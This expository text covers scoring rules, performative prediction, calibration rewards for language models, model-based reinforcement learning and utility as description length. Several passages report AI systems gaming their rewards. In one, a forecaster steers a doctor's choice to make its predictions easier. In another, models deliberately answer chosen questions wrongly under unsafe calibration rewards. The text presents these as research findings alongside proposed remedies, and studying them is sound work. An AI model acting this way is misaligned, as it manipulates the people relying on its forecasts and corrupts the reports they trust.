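One fix is to change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error as small as the employer likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under these rules, an error near one probability may reduce the forecaster's pay millions of times as much as the same error near another, so the forecaster has little reason to be careful where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even in the yes-or-no case, a forecaster at the bank would still prefer one honest answer to the others, either the lowest or the highest.

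Another repair is to have the forecaster treat the current probability of a run as fixed, adjust its report to match, observe the new probability and repeat, rather than choose the report and its consequences together. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Both end up honest and neither aims for a particular result, but the final probability of a run depends on an arbitrary starting point. A prediction market in which each trader has only a small influence also ends close to an honest answer.

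A decision maker could also ask the forecaster what would happen under each available action. Suppose treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B succeeds 10% of the time. If the forecasts are honest, a doctor who wants a success will choose A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score will be −0.24. If the forecaster instead says that A never works, the doctor will choose B, so the false forecast about A is never tested. The expected score then rises to −0.09, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

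*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes solving this with competition between two forecasters. Each predicts the results of every action and receives its own score minus the other's. Steering the doctor toward B no longer helps, because an easier prediction raises both scores equally. The paper proves that forecasters in this zero-sum competition have no incentive to influence the doctor's choice, and that only zero-sum competition has this property. In toy experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate outcomes, and models that already did so stopped after the training. The advantage may not fully cancel if one forecaster knows more than the other about an action, since it would then gain from having that action chosen.

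Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the standard model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a forecaster that reports a set of self-consistent values determined by a fixed mathematical rule, so it can't favour one value over another. However, a set is harder to act on than a single number, and according to the paper, proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting sets.

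### Training language models with scoring rules

Developers now use scoring rules as rewards for language models, the AI systems that generate text. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess then costs nothing, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q along with its answer and added a Brier score to the reward:

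$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

The first term is essential because the model is forecasting whether its own answer is correct, and it chooses that answer. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets −0.25. With the combined reward, an answer that is correct with probability p gets an average of p² if the confidence is honest. This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score changes the average to p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. This is negative when p is below about 0.65, so on hard questions the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence,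 which still gets 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from many of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table gives results on the original question set (HotpotQA) and averages over six others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

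| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the correctness-only model the same instructions, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the Brier term still had a large error, 0.21, and sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers.

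In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model trained to forecast news events with only a Brier-based reward answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples. The paper's explanation is that a correct guess with low confidence earned too little reward to encourage guessing. Adding a separate reward for accuracy reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4% of samples and made the model more accurate.

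*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards are safe in general. Honest confidence must earn the most for any given answer, and the expected reward for honest confidence must rise with the chance of being right. Correctness plus k times the Brier score meets these conditions only if k is at most 1. Damani and colleagues had proved their result for scores with limited penalties, but Tan and colleagues show that scores with unlimited penalties can also be safe. One of their rewards gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for confident errors has no limit, yet an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more in expectation. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards sometimes chose particular questions to answer wrongly on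 purpose, whereas models trained with safe rewards resisted doing so.

A proper score is enough by itself when the model forecasts events in the news rather than whether its own answer is correct. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events that had already been resolved. They gave each copy only news from before the forecast date and rewarded it with a different strictly proper score. Two of the scores, from the beta family, are mixtures of bets like the tickets above. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low prices, and Beta(8,8) on prices near one half. The table gives results on 965 new questions. The Brier losses omit the minus sign, so lower is better.

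| Training reward | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave every event the same 28.5% chance, the share that happened, would have a Brier loss of 0.204. All five rewards have the same ideal report, but a model with limited data and training never reaches it, and the rewards differ in how heavily they penalize the remaining errors. The logarithmic and Brier models each did best on their own measure, though the margins were small and varied between training runs. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because most of the events were unlikely and its weight is concentrated near even odds. The ranking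 is tentative because Turtel and colleagues trained most of the models only once and didn't tune the settings for each reward.

Using past events also prevents the forecasts from affecting the outcomes. Once people act on a trained model's forecasts, the forecasts can affect outcomes, and training that continues on live events could start to reward the model for influencing them. *FutureWorld* (2026) already trains agents on live questions, with the Brier score as the reward, and reports that their forecasts improved over consecutive days of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a model with 14 billion parameters that, after training with a proper score, matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

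Because the logarithmic score's penalty can be infinite, one confident error could overwhelm everything else in training. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited reported probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the loss at about 6.9 nats. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to update a forecast over several dates, shows that honest reporting remains optimal when a strictly proper score is summed across the dates. But it notes that the logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper once it has a floor on probabilities. Lowering a probability that is already below the floor doesn't increase the penalty, so a forecaster can move the remaining probability to other outcomes and gain slightly by reporting that rare events are impossible.

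## A reinforcement learner that plans with a learned model

The square-root bound limits how much expected reward an agent can lose in a single decision because its model is wrong. A robot or a game-playing program makes many decisions in a row, and each action affects the situation it faces next, so a small error in its model can lead to a large loss.

Reinforcement learning describes the situation at each step as a state, s. The agent chooses an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A model-based agent records the transitions it experiences, fits a model Q(s′ | s, a) to them, and plans by finding the actions that would earn the most reward if Q were correct. This usually takes less real experience than pure trial and error, which helps when gathering experience is slow or dangerous.

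In this section, we assume that the agent knows the rewards, that each lies between 0 and 1, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as one now, and the discounted total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total reward from that state onward. Logarithms are natural.

### From a one-step error to a long-run error

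The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first proved in 2002, limits how much a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the real environment. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between P and Q over all states and actions. This distance is half the sum of |P(s′) − Q(s′)| over the next states, so an ε of 0.001 means that, for any state and action, the model puts at most 0.1% of the probability on the wrong next states.

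Fix a policy, and write V_P(s) for its value in the environment and V_Q(s) for its value in the model. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel in the subtraction, leaving

$$V_P(s)-V_Q(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s')-Q(s')\big]V_Q(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\big[V_P(s')-V_Q(s')\big].$$

The sum containing P − Q is the effect of one wrong prediction. Moving a probability of ε from the best next state to the worst changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ), because all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The other sum carries forward the errors from later steps. If Δ is the largest gap at any state, then

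$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 9.9.

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds, whereas regret compares two policies in the real world. Let π* be the best policy in the environment and π_Q the best in the model. Adding and subtracting their values in the model gives

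$$V_P^{\pi^*}-V_P^{\pi_Q}=\big[V_P^{\pi^*}-V_Q^{\pi^*}\big]+\big[V_Q^{\pi^*}-V_Q^{\pi_Q}\big]+\big[V_Q^{\pi_Q}-V_P^{\pi_Q}\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π_Q is the best policy in the model. Each of the other two is at most 9.9, so the planned policy loses at most 19.8 out of 100.

The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to its total reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the limit grows with the square of this horizon. One factor of the horizon comes from the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other from how much each error can reduce the total reward.

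### Why the guarantee is often loose

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma counts some errors more than once. It adds a fresh ε at every step, so over a long horizon the misplaced probability can come to more than 100%. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its size at each step. For a single policy, the largest possible gap is then

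$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

or about 9.0 in the example. The table doubles both limits to cover a planned policy, with ε = 0.001 throughout.

| Discount factor | Most an agent can earn | Loss limit, simulation lemma | Loss limit, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 999.5 |

In the last row, the lemma allows a loss of twice what anyone could earn, and the sharper formula rules out almost nothing.

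Losses can come close to these limits. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 must choose between two jobs. Job A gives a reward of 1 per step and never ends, while job B gives 0.91 per step and has a 0.1% chance of ending permanently after each step. The agent's model wrongly assigns this risk to A instead of B, so it values A at 90.99 and B at 91. The agent therefore chooses B, which is actually worth 82.8, over A, which is worth 100, and loses 17.2.

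This example depends on the model being wrong about the most important event in the agent's world. Most errors shift probability between states of similar value. If the best and worst states differ in value by at most 1 under both policies, the same derivation limits the loss to 0.2 instead of 19.8. The lemma also assumes the errors are as large as possible in every state and all push in the same direction.

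Developers can measure a model's error only on the data they have. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average KL divergence on that data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, a departure of 0.01 nats adds 2,800 to the limit, although no total reward can exceed 100, so the guarantee is almost useless for an agent that plans in order to do something new.

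### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a model by maximum likelihood, which minimises its average surprisal at the recorded transitions. By the basic identity, training can reduce only the divergence D(P||Q), averaged here over the recorded states and actions. For Kelly's gambler, the divergence equalled the growth lost. A planner's reward isn't tied to log-probability in this way, so reducing the divergence may not increase the reward.

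Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and measured it on two simulated tasks. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. For each model, they compared the likelihood it gave to recorded transitions with the average reward from ten trials of planning with it. Models that gave a higher likelihood to transitions from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend for transitions drawn from the full range of states.

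Researchers also searched for a model that predicted well but led the agent to plan badly. They took a cartpole model with which the agent earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. With the altered model, the agent earned 98, although the likelihood rose slightly. The agent's planned actions were similar under both models except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions had a large effect. The experiment shows that such models exist close to ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them.

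As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to the path did worse, because they were unreliable whenever the cart strayed from it.

### How planning exploits errors

Planning makes a model's errors more harmful because it favours plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose an agent compares one plan worth 60 with ten plans worth 50 each, and its estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. It picks the best plan about two times in three. With 1,000 plans worth 50 each, it picks the best one only about one time in eight, even though its estimates are just as accurate. At least one of the inferior plans will probably have a large error in its favour,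 so a more thorough search can lead to a worse choice.

The errors are also likely to be largest where the planner searches. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that candidate plans often lead to states unlike any in the training data. It defines a "hole" as a plan that does well in the model but badly in reality. The planner tends to pick holes, whereas no harm is done if the model underrates a plan that is already bad. A low average error on the training data doesn't limit how much the model overrates a hole, because the data may contain nothing like it. The paper suggests gathering data where holes occur or penalizing plans that lead to states unlike the training data.

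*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes training the model against an opponent that searches for the policy whose value in the model is furthest from its real value. Training then adjusts the model to reduce that gap. In the paper's experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

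### More information, but less of what matters

A model can become more accurate by every general measure and still become less useful, because it can gain a lot of irrelevant information while losing a little essential information. Suppose a delivery robot leaves its depot through one of two tunnels. Exactly one tunnel is open each morning, and nine times in ten it is the north one. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it chooses the open tunnel. The depot also has ten advertising screens, and each independently shows its usual advert nine times in ten.

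| Model | Tunnels | Screens | D(P\|\|Q), nats | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 50/50 for each | 3.68 | 0.9 |
| B | probabilities reversed | correct | 1.76 | 0.1 |

The robot earns a ninth as much reward with model B as with model A, even though model B has less than half the divergence. If the robot must leave the depot for every errand, model B is also worse for nearly all the goals the robot might have, so it still does worse when reward is averaged over goals.

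One objection is that accuracy always means accuracy on some set of predictions, and the right set here is the predictions the planner uses. Model A is more accurate on those. This is correct, but it implies that likelihood on recorded data can be the wrong measure. This definition of accuracy is also hard to apply, because the predictions a planner uses depend on the plans it considers, which depend on the model.

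A stronger reply is that a general model is useful for many goals once it is accurate enough. A model makes the robot prefer the wrong tunnel only if it gives the north tunnel a probability of at most one half, which alone adds at least 0.368 nats to its divergence. With any model whose total divergence is below 0.368 nats, the robot therefore earns the full expected reward of 0.9. Such a model would also identify the usual advert on every screen, so it would work equally well for a robot whose reward depended on one of the screens. Both models in the table have divergences far above this threshold. The argument against accuracy therefore applies to comparisons between imperfect models, which are nearly all the comparisons made in complicated environments.

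### Training a model for the decisions it will support

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on objective mismatch and found that the most common remedy was to train the model to get values right rather than observations. Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues had proposed this in 2017 under the name value-aware model learning. The training error is the square of

$$\sum_{s'}\big[Q(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s'),$$

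where V is the agent's current estimate of how much each state is worth. This is the same quantity that creates new error at each step of the simulation lemma. In the depot, it ignores the screens entirely, because the same tunnels are open whatever the screens show.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines when one model can replace another. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same sum of immediate reward and discounted average value of the next state for every policy and value function in those sets. Many models may be equivalent to the true one, and the agent can use the simplest.

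The more uses a model must serve, the fewer models are suitable. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a model consists of 40,000 transition probabilities. A model that must get ten independent value functions right for every action can still vary in as many as 36,000 dimensions, but only the true model gets 100 independent value functions right. This supports the reply that general competence needs general accuracy, since an agent that must handle every possible goal cannot safely ignore anything.

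Grimm and colleagues tested models with too little capacity to represent the whole environment, on two small grid tasks and on cartpole. Agents that planned with value-equivalent models got more reward than agents that planned with maximum-likelihood models, especially when capacity was very limited. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari games, as an application of value equivalence, because its model predicts rewards, values and good moves instead of the next image.

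These training methods can introduce their own errors. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that the usual loss is biased when the model makes random predictions. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The loss compares the value of a state drawn from the model with the value of the state that really occurred, and squares the difference. If the model gives the good state a probability of q, the average loss is

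$$100\,(0.9+q-1.8q)=90-80q.$$

This loss is smallest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards false certainty, as the linear score does to a forecaster. Subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions, 100q(1 − q), corrects this. The loss becomes 100(q − 0.9)² + 9, which is smallest at the true probability, q = 0.9.

### A lower bound on the real reward

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward in the real environment. Raising this bound raises the guaranteed minimum expected reward.

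A single random outcome x with a positive reward R(x) shows how the bound works. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) turns an average over the environment into an average over the model:

$$\ln\sum_x P(x)R(x)=\ln\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,R(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x Q(x)\ln R(x)-D(Q\|P).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The arguments of the divergence are in the opposite order from those in the gambler's divergence because the average is now over outcomes that the model generates. If the model omits an outcome that has a 10% chance, the penalty is only 0.105 nats, although a gambler who made the same mistake would eventually go broke. The penalty is infinite if the model includes an impossible outcome.

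The extension to many steps uses a random stopping time. Suppose the process continues after each step with probability γ. It then stops at step H with probability (1 − γ)γ^H, so the expected reward at the stopping step is 1 − γ times the discounted total. Next, weight each history from the model by the product of P/Q over its transitions, and take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The transition at step t is part of the history if the process gets that far, which has probability γ^t. The result is

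$$\ln \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r_t\Big],$$

$$\tilde r_t=(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{r_t}{1-\gamma}+\ln\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{Q(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state at step t.

The agent trains in its model but receives the altered reward r̃. The log-ratio penalises it for relying on transitions more likely in the model than in reality. On average, the penalty at each step is D(Q||P) for the current state and action. Like the gambler's growth rate, the formula has a payoff term and a mismatch term, but it has no entropy term and is only a lower bound.

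The model that maximises this bound is optimistic, overstating the probability of high-reward outcomes. If a single outcome is worth 4 or 1 with equal probability, the expected reward is 2.5, but the one-outcome bound guarantees only 2 with an accurate model. A model that gives the better outcome a probability of 0.8 raises the guarantee to 2.5. Eysenbach and colleagues find the same optimism over many steps, where the best model makes each history more likely in proportion to its reward. The penalty prevents this optimism from inflating the estimate. Without it, the 0.8 model would predict an average reward of 3.4.

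In a grid world where random gusts pushed the agent around, the learned model predicted gusts that blew towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained on the true dynamics. In another grid world, the model was too coarse to represent the walls. The penalty kept the agent away from places where the model was unreliable. Without it, an agent tried to walk through a wall.

The bound is harder to use on larger tasks. Nobody knows the real transition probabilities, so a classifier has to estimate the log-ratio by learning to tell real transitions from modelled ones. If the classifier is wrong, the guarantee fails. The penalty also discouraged exploration and reduced performance in continuous control tasks, so Eysenbach and colleagues dropped it from the policy's reward in their robotic experiments while still training the model with their new objective. This version roughly matched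 a leading maximum-likelihood method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks, but these results don't test the bound.

### Measurements of accuracy and success

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, better predictions increased the agent's reward when the model was poor or when they changed which action the agent chose. Among models that are already fairly good, average accuracy does not reliably indicate which will give the agent the most reward.

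Much of the evidence concerns latent world models, which predict a compressed numerical summary of the next image. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training such a model on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. The first pass through the data reduced prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, error kept falling but success barely changed. Across the fifteen models saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. In TwoRoom, a navigation task, a 93% reduction in error produced no detectable improvement.

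In regions of PushT with little training data, success rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass and then stopped improving, so the task had not simply become too easy. However, each evaluation used only 50 test runs, which Cheung and He estimate is too few to detect effects smaller than 4 to 7 percentage points. Later gains in accuracy may have raised success by less than that.

The effect of model accuracy also depends on how far away the goal is. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a model whose one-step errors differ by up to a factor of seven. Planning with the more accurate versions worked better for nearby goals, but for distant goals the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes this failure to the planner's objective, the measure it uses to compare plans,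 rather than to model errors that build up over many steps. With one published model, planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and the follow-up concludes that the model itself needed no improvement.

An agent may plan badly even when its model predicts well. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides failures into errors by the model and errors in the search for a plan. Making the planner hold each decision for longer raised success in ten of thirteen settings, although the gain was statistically significant in only one environment.

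Which states a model predicts accurately can matter more than how accurate it is overall. In training runs compared by You and colleagues, success at control differed by up to fourteen percentage points but was essentially uncorrelated with the model's one-step error on held-out data. Success was correlated with the model's accuracy on the states that the planner's candidate actions could reach.

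*World-in-World* (2025) found a similar problem with video models for robots when it let agents act on the models' predictions. The agents' success depended more on how well the predicted video followed their actions than on how realistic it looked.

For language-model agents, some of the apparent benefit of learning to predict comes from the training process itself. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They rewarded one version for predicting the next observation correctly, another for matching an observation from a different point in the data, and a third at random. The table gives results when the game listed the available actions.

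| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the predictions much worse but kept 23 of the 26 points gained in single attempts. All three trained versions made fewer invalid moves and spent less time repeating themselves. Without the list of actions, the version trained on true observations was the least successful of the three. Separately, *Dyna-Think* (2025) reports a correlation of at least 0.32 between agents' prediction accuracy on a task and their success rate. This correlation is compatible with Che and colleagues' results, because easy tasks may be easier both to predict and to complete.

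Che and colleagues' agents could act without consulting their predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that giving agents the option to query a world model as a tool isn't enough. Most agents rarely used it, and in agent tasks most performed worse with it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in ALFWorld. At each step, a language model proposed four actions, a world model predicted what would follow each one, and a separate network estimated the chance of success from there. The agent took the action with the highest estimate. The experiment varied only the source of the predictions, so it is an unusually direct test of how their accuracy affects the agent's success.

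| How the agent chose among its proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no predictions | 56.9% |
| Predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| True outcomes | 70.4% |

Success rose with each improvement in the predictions. The agent succeeded in about 13 more of the 274 test games with the trained model than with the untrained one, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain. The trained model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Although these observations were rarer, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1% when Gao and colleagues removed the newly revealed objects from the true outcomes, which is below the result with the untrained model.

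## A controller that steers the world toward a goal

The planner's rewards were numbers attached to states. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth turns such numbers into a target distribution T, so that the reward for an outcome becomes the logarithm of its probability under T. A utility function u expresses the same preferences after multiplication by a positive constant α and addition of a constant β. If the number of outcomes is finite, some β always makes the probabilities defined by

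$$\log T(x) = \alpha\,u(x) + \beta$$

add up to 1. Better outcomes then have higher probabilities. With logarithms in base 2, as in this section except where noted, the expected reward is

$$\sum_x P(x)\log T(x) = -H(P) - D(P\|T).$$

This is the basic identity with the goal T in place of the model Q, so the divergence measures how far P is from the goal rather than the model's error. A controller reduces the divergence by acting to change P.

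Ortega and Braun had published the same conversion in 2009, alongside their derivation of reward as log-probability. They call 1/α the temperature, because T has the same formula that physicists use for the probabilities of states with different energies. They state their theorem for any countable set of outcomes whose utility has an upper limit, but this condition is slightly too weak, since infinitely many outcomes with the same utility can't have equal probabilities that add up to 1. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that the same average log-probability is one term of expected free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in active inference.

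### Maximising reward does not mean matching the target

The agent does not necessarily try to make the world look like T. Suppose there are two outcomes, and T assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The table compares, in bits, four things the agent might bring about.

| P | Entropy | D(P\|\|T) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | −1.03 |
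| 0, 1 | 0 | 1.32 | −1.32 |

The controller gets a higher expected reward by making the first outcome certain than by matching the target exactly. The expected reward is a weighted average of log 0.6 and log 0.4, so it is highest when all the weight is on the first outcome. The controller chooses these weights, whereas Kelly's gambler did best by matching because he chose the distribution inside the logarithm.

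One commenter on Wentworth's post concluded that "it's all about the entropy term", because an agent with full control always reduces the entropy to zero. Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent makes certain. The top and bottom rows of the table both have zero entropy, so only the divergence separates them.

A designer who wants the agent to match T has to reward −D(P||T) alone, which amounts to adding a bonus for unpredictability. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) discusses control methods that start from a target distribution in this way, and notes that minimizing D(P||T) can lead to a different policy from minimizing D(T||P). Suppose T assigns probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 to three outcomes, and a machine can either always produce the first outcome or produce all three equally often. The constant output is better under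 D(P||T), which is 1.01 bits for it and 1.31 bits for the even mixture. The mixture is better under D(T||P), which is 0.51 bits for it and infinite for the constant output, because the constant output never produces the second or third outcome.

The split between entropy and divergence also depends on the scale of the utility function. Suppose the agent can make the better outcome happen 90% of the time, and start with the utility function that gave a T of 0.6 and 0.4.

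| Utility multiplied by | T | Entropy of P, bits | D(P\|\|T), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.469 | 0.326 |
| 5.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.983, 0.017 | 0.469 | 0.141 |

The agent's preferences are the same in every row. In the middle row, the divergence is zero, but the agent would still prefer the better outcome to be certain. A small D(P||T) is therefore weak evidence that an agent has done as well as it could, unless something outside the utility function fixes α.

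The choice of variables also matters, because adding some can hold the entropy constant, as Wentworth shows. Suppose an agent decides whether a fair coin or a fair die will determine a prize. The coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the die 2.585 bits, so the decision changes the entropy of the prize. But if the coin toss and the die roll both take place, and the description of the world includes both results, its entropy is 3.585 bits whatever the agent decides. The decision then changes only the divergence, and the agent behaves as before.

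### Does the rewriting add anything?

In the comments, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how minimising the length of a description could be the same as maximising paperclips. The length can't fall below zero bits, but the number of paperclips in the world has no upper limit, so neither does the utility of an agent that wants them. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before the agent improves it. If at most 10 paperclips are possible, the description might shrink from 100 bits to 1. If 10^100 are possible, it might start at 10^101 bits.

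Wentworth gave a more formal reply, which caps the number of paperclips at n. The description length of a world with k paperclips is then log Z_n − αk, where Z_n is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As the cap rises, log Z_n grows without limit, but it is the same for every k, so each extra paperclip still saves α bits and the agent's ranking of outcomes is preserved. Without a cap, however, T is not a probability distribution, so D(P||T) is not a proper measure of distance from the goal.

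Another commenter doubted that the number of bits saved means much. The commenter's example was a world with 2^100 possible states and a person who likes a random three quarters of them equally and hates the rest. Moving from an unknown state to a liked one saves only 0.42 bits, however much the person cares. Wentworth considered this a strength, because a person who likes most states is easy to satisfy, and satisfying them leaves plenty of room for what others want. He added that utility, unlike the number of bits, has no natural units.

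The commenter then described a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row takes far more work than filling the bottom row, but each result is one arrangement out of the same number of possibilities. Wentworth replied that the energy could have served other goals, so a full description of the world would include the energy used. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because the same energy can turn either one enormous die or a thousand small ones to a chosen face, but the number of bits saved is very different.

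Both are partly right. The number of bits is a useful measure of how small a target is within the set of possibilities, but it doesn't measure the value of reaching the target or the resources needed to reach it. Rewriting expected utility in bits leaves its predictions about what agents do unchanged, because only the units differ.

### Where a wrong model enters

The formula does not contain Q, so an agent's beliefs matter only through the action they lead it to choose. When a reader took one of the two distributions for the agent's beliefs, Wentworth clarified that P is an observer's view of the world and T is what something is steering the world toward.

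Suppose T is 0.6 and 0.4 again, and the agent can pull one of two levers. Lever A produces the better outcome 90% of the time and lever B 50% of the time, so their expected rewards are −0.795 and −1.029 bits. An agent that confuses the levers pulls B and loses 0.234 bits, whereas the divergence D(P||Q) for lever B is 0.737 bits. As in any decision based on a forecast, the loss is a divergence specific to the payoffs. It isn't a KL divergence, even though the reward is a log-probability, because the logarithm applies to T rather than Q.

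### How much must a controller know?

Information theory constrains how much information a successful controller must have about the current state of the world. Earplugs block some sound without measuring it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones record the incoming sound and play its inverse. Engineers call the first kind of device open-loop and the second closed-loop, but we will call them "blind" and "sighted". X is the state before the controller acts, A is its action, and Y is the state afterwards. A blind controller chooses A without any information about X, though it may choose at random.

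The central result, which first appeared in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, limits how much a controller can reduce entropy:

$$H(X)-H(Y)\;\le\;\Delta_{\text{blind}}+I(X;A).$$

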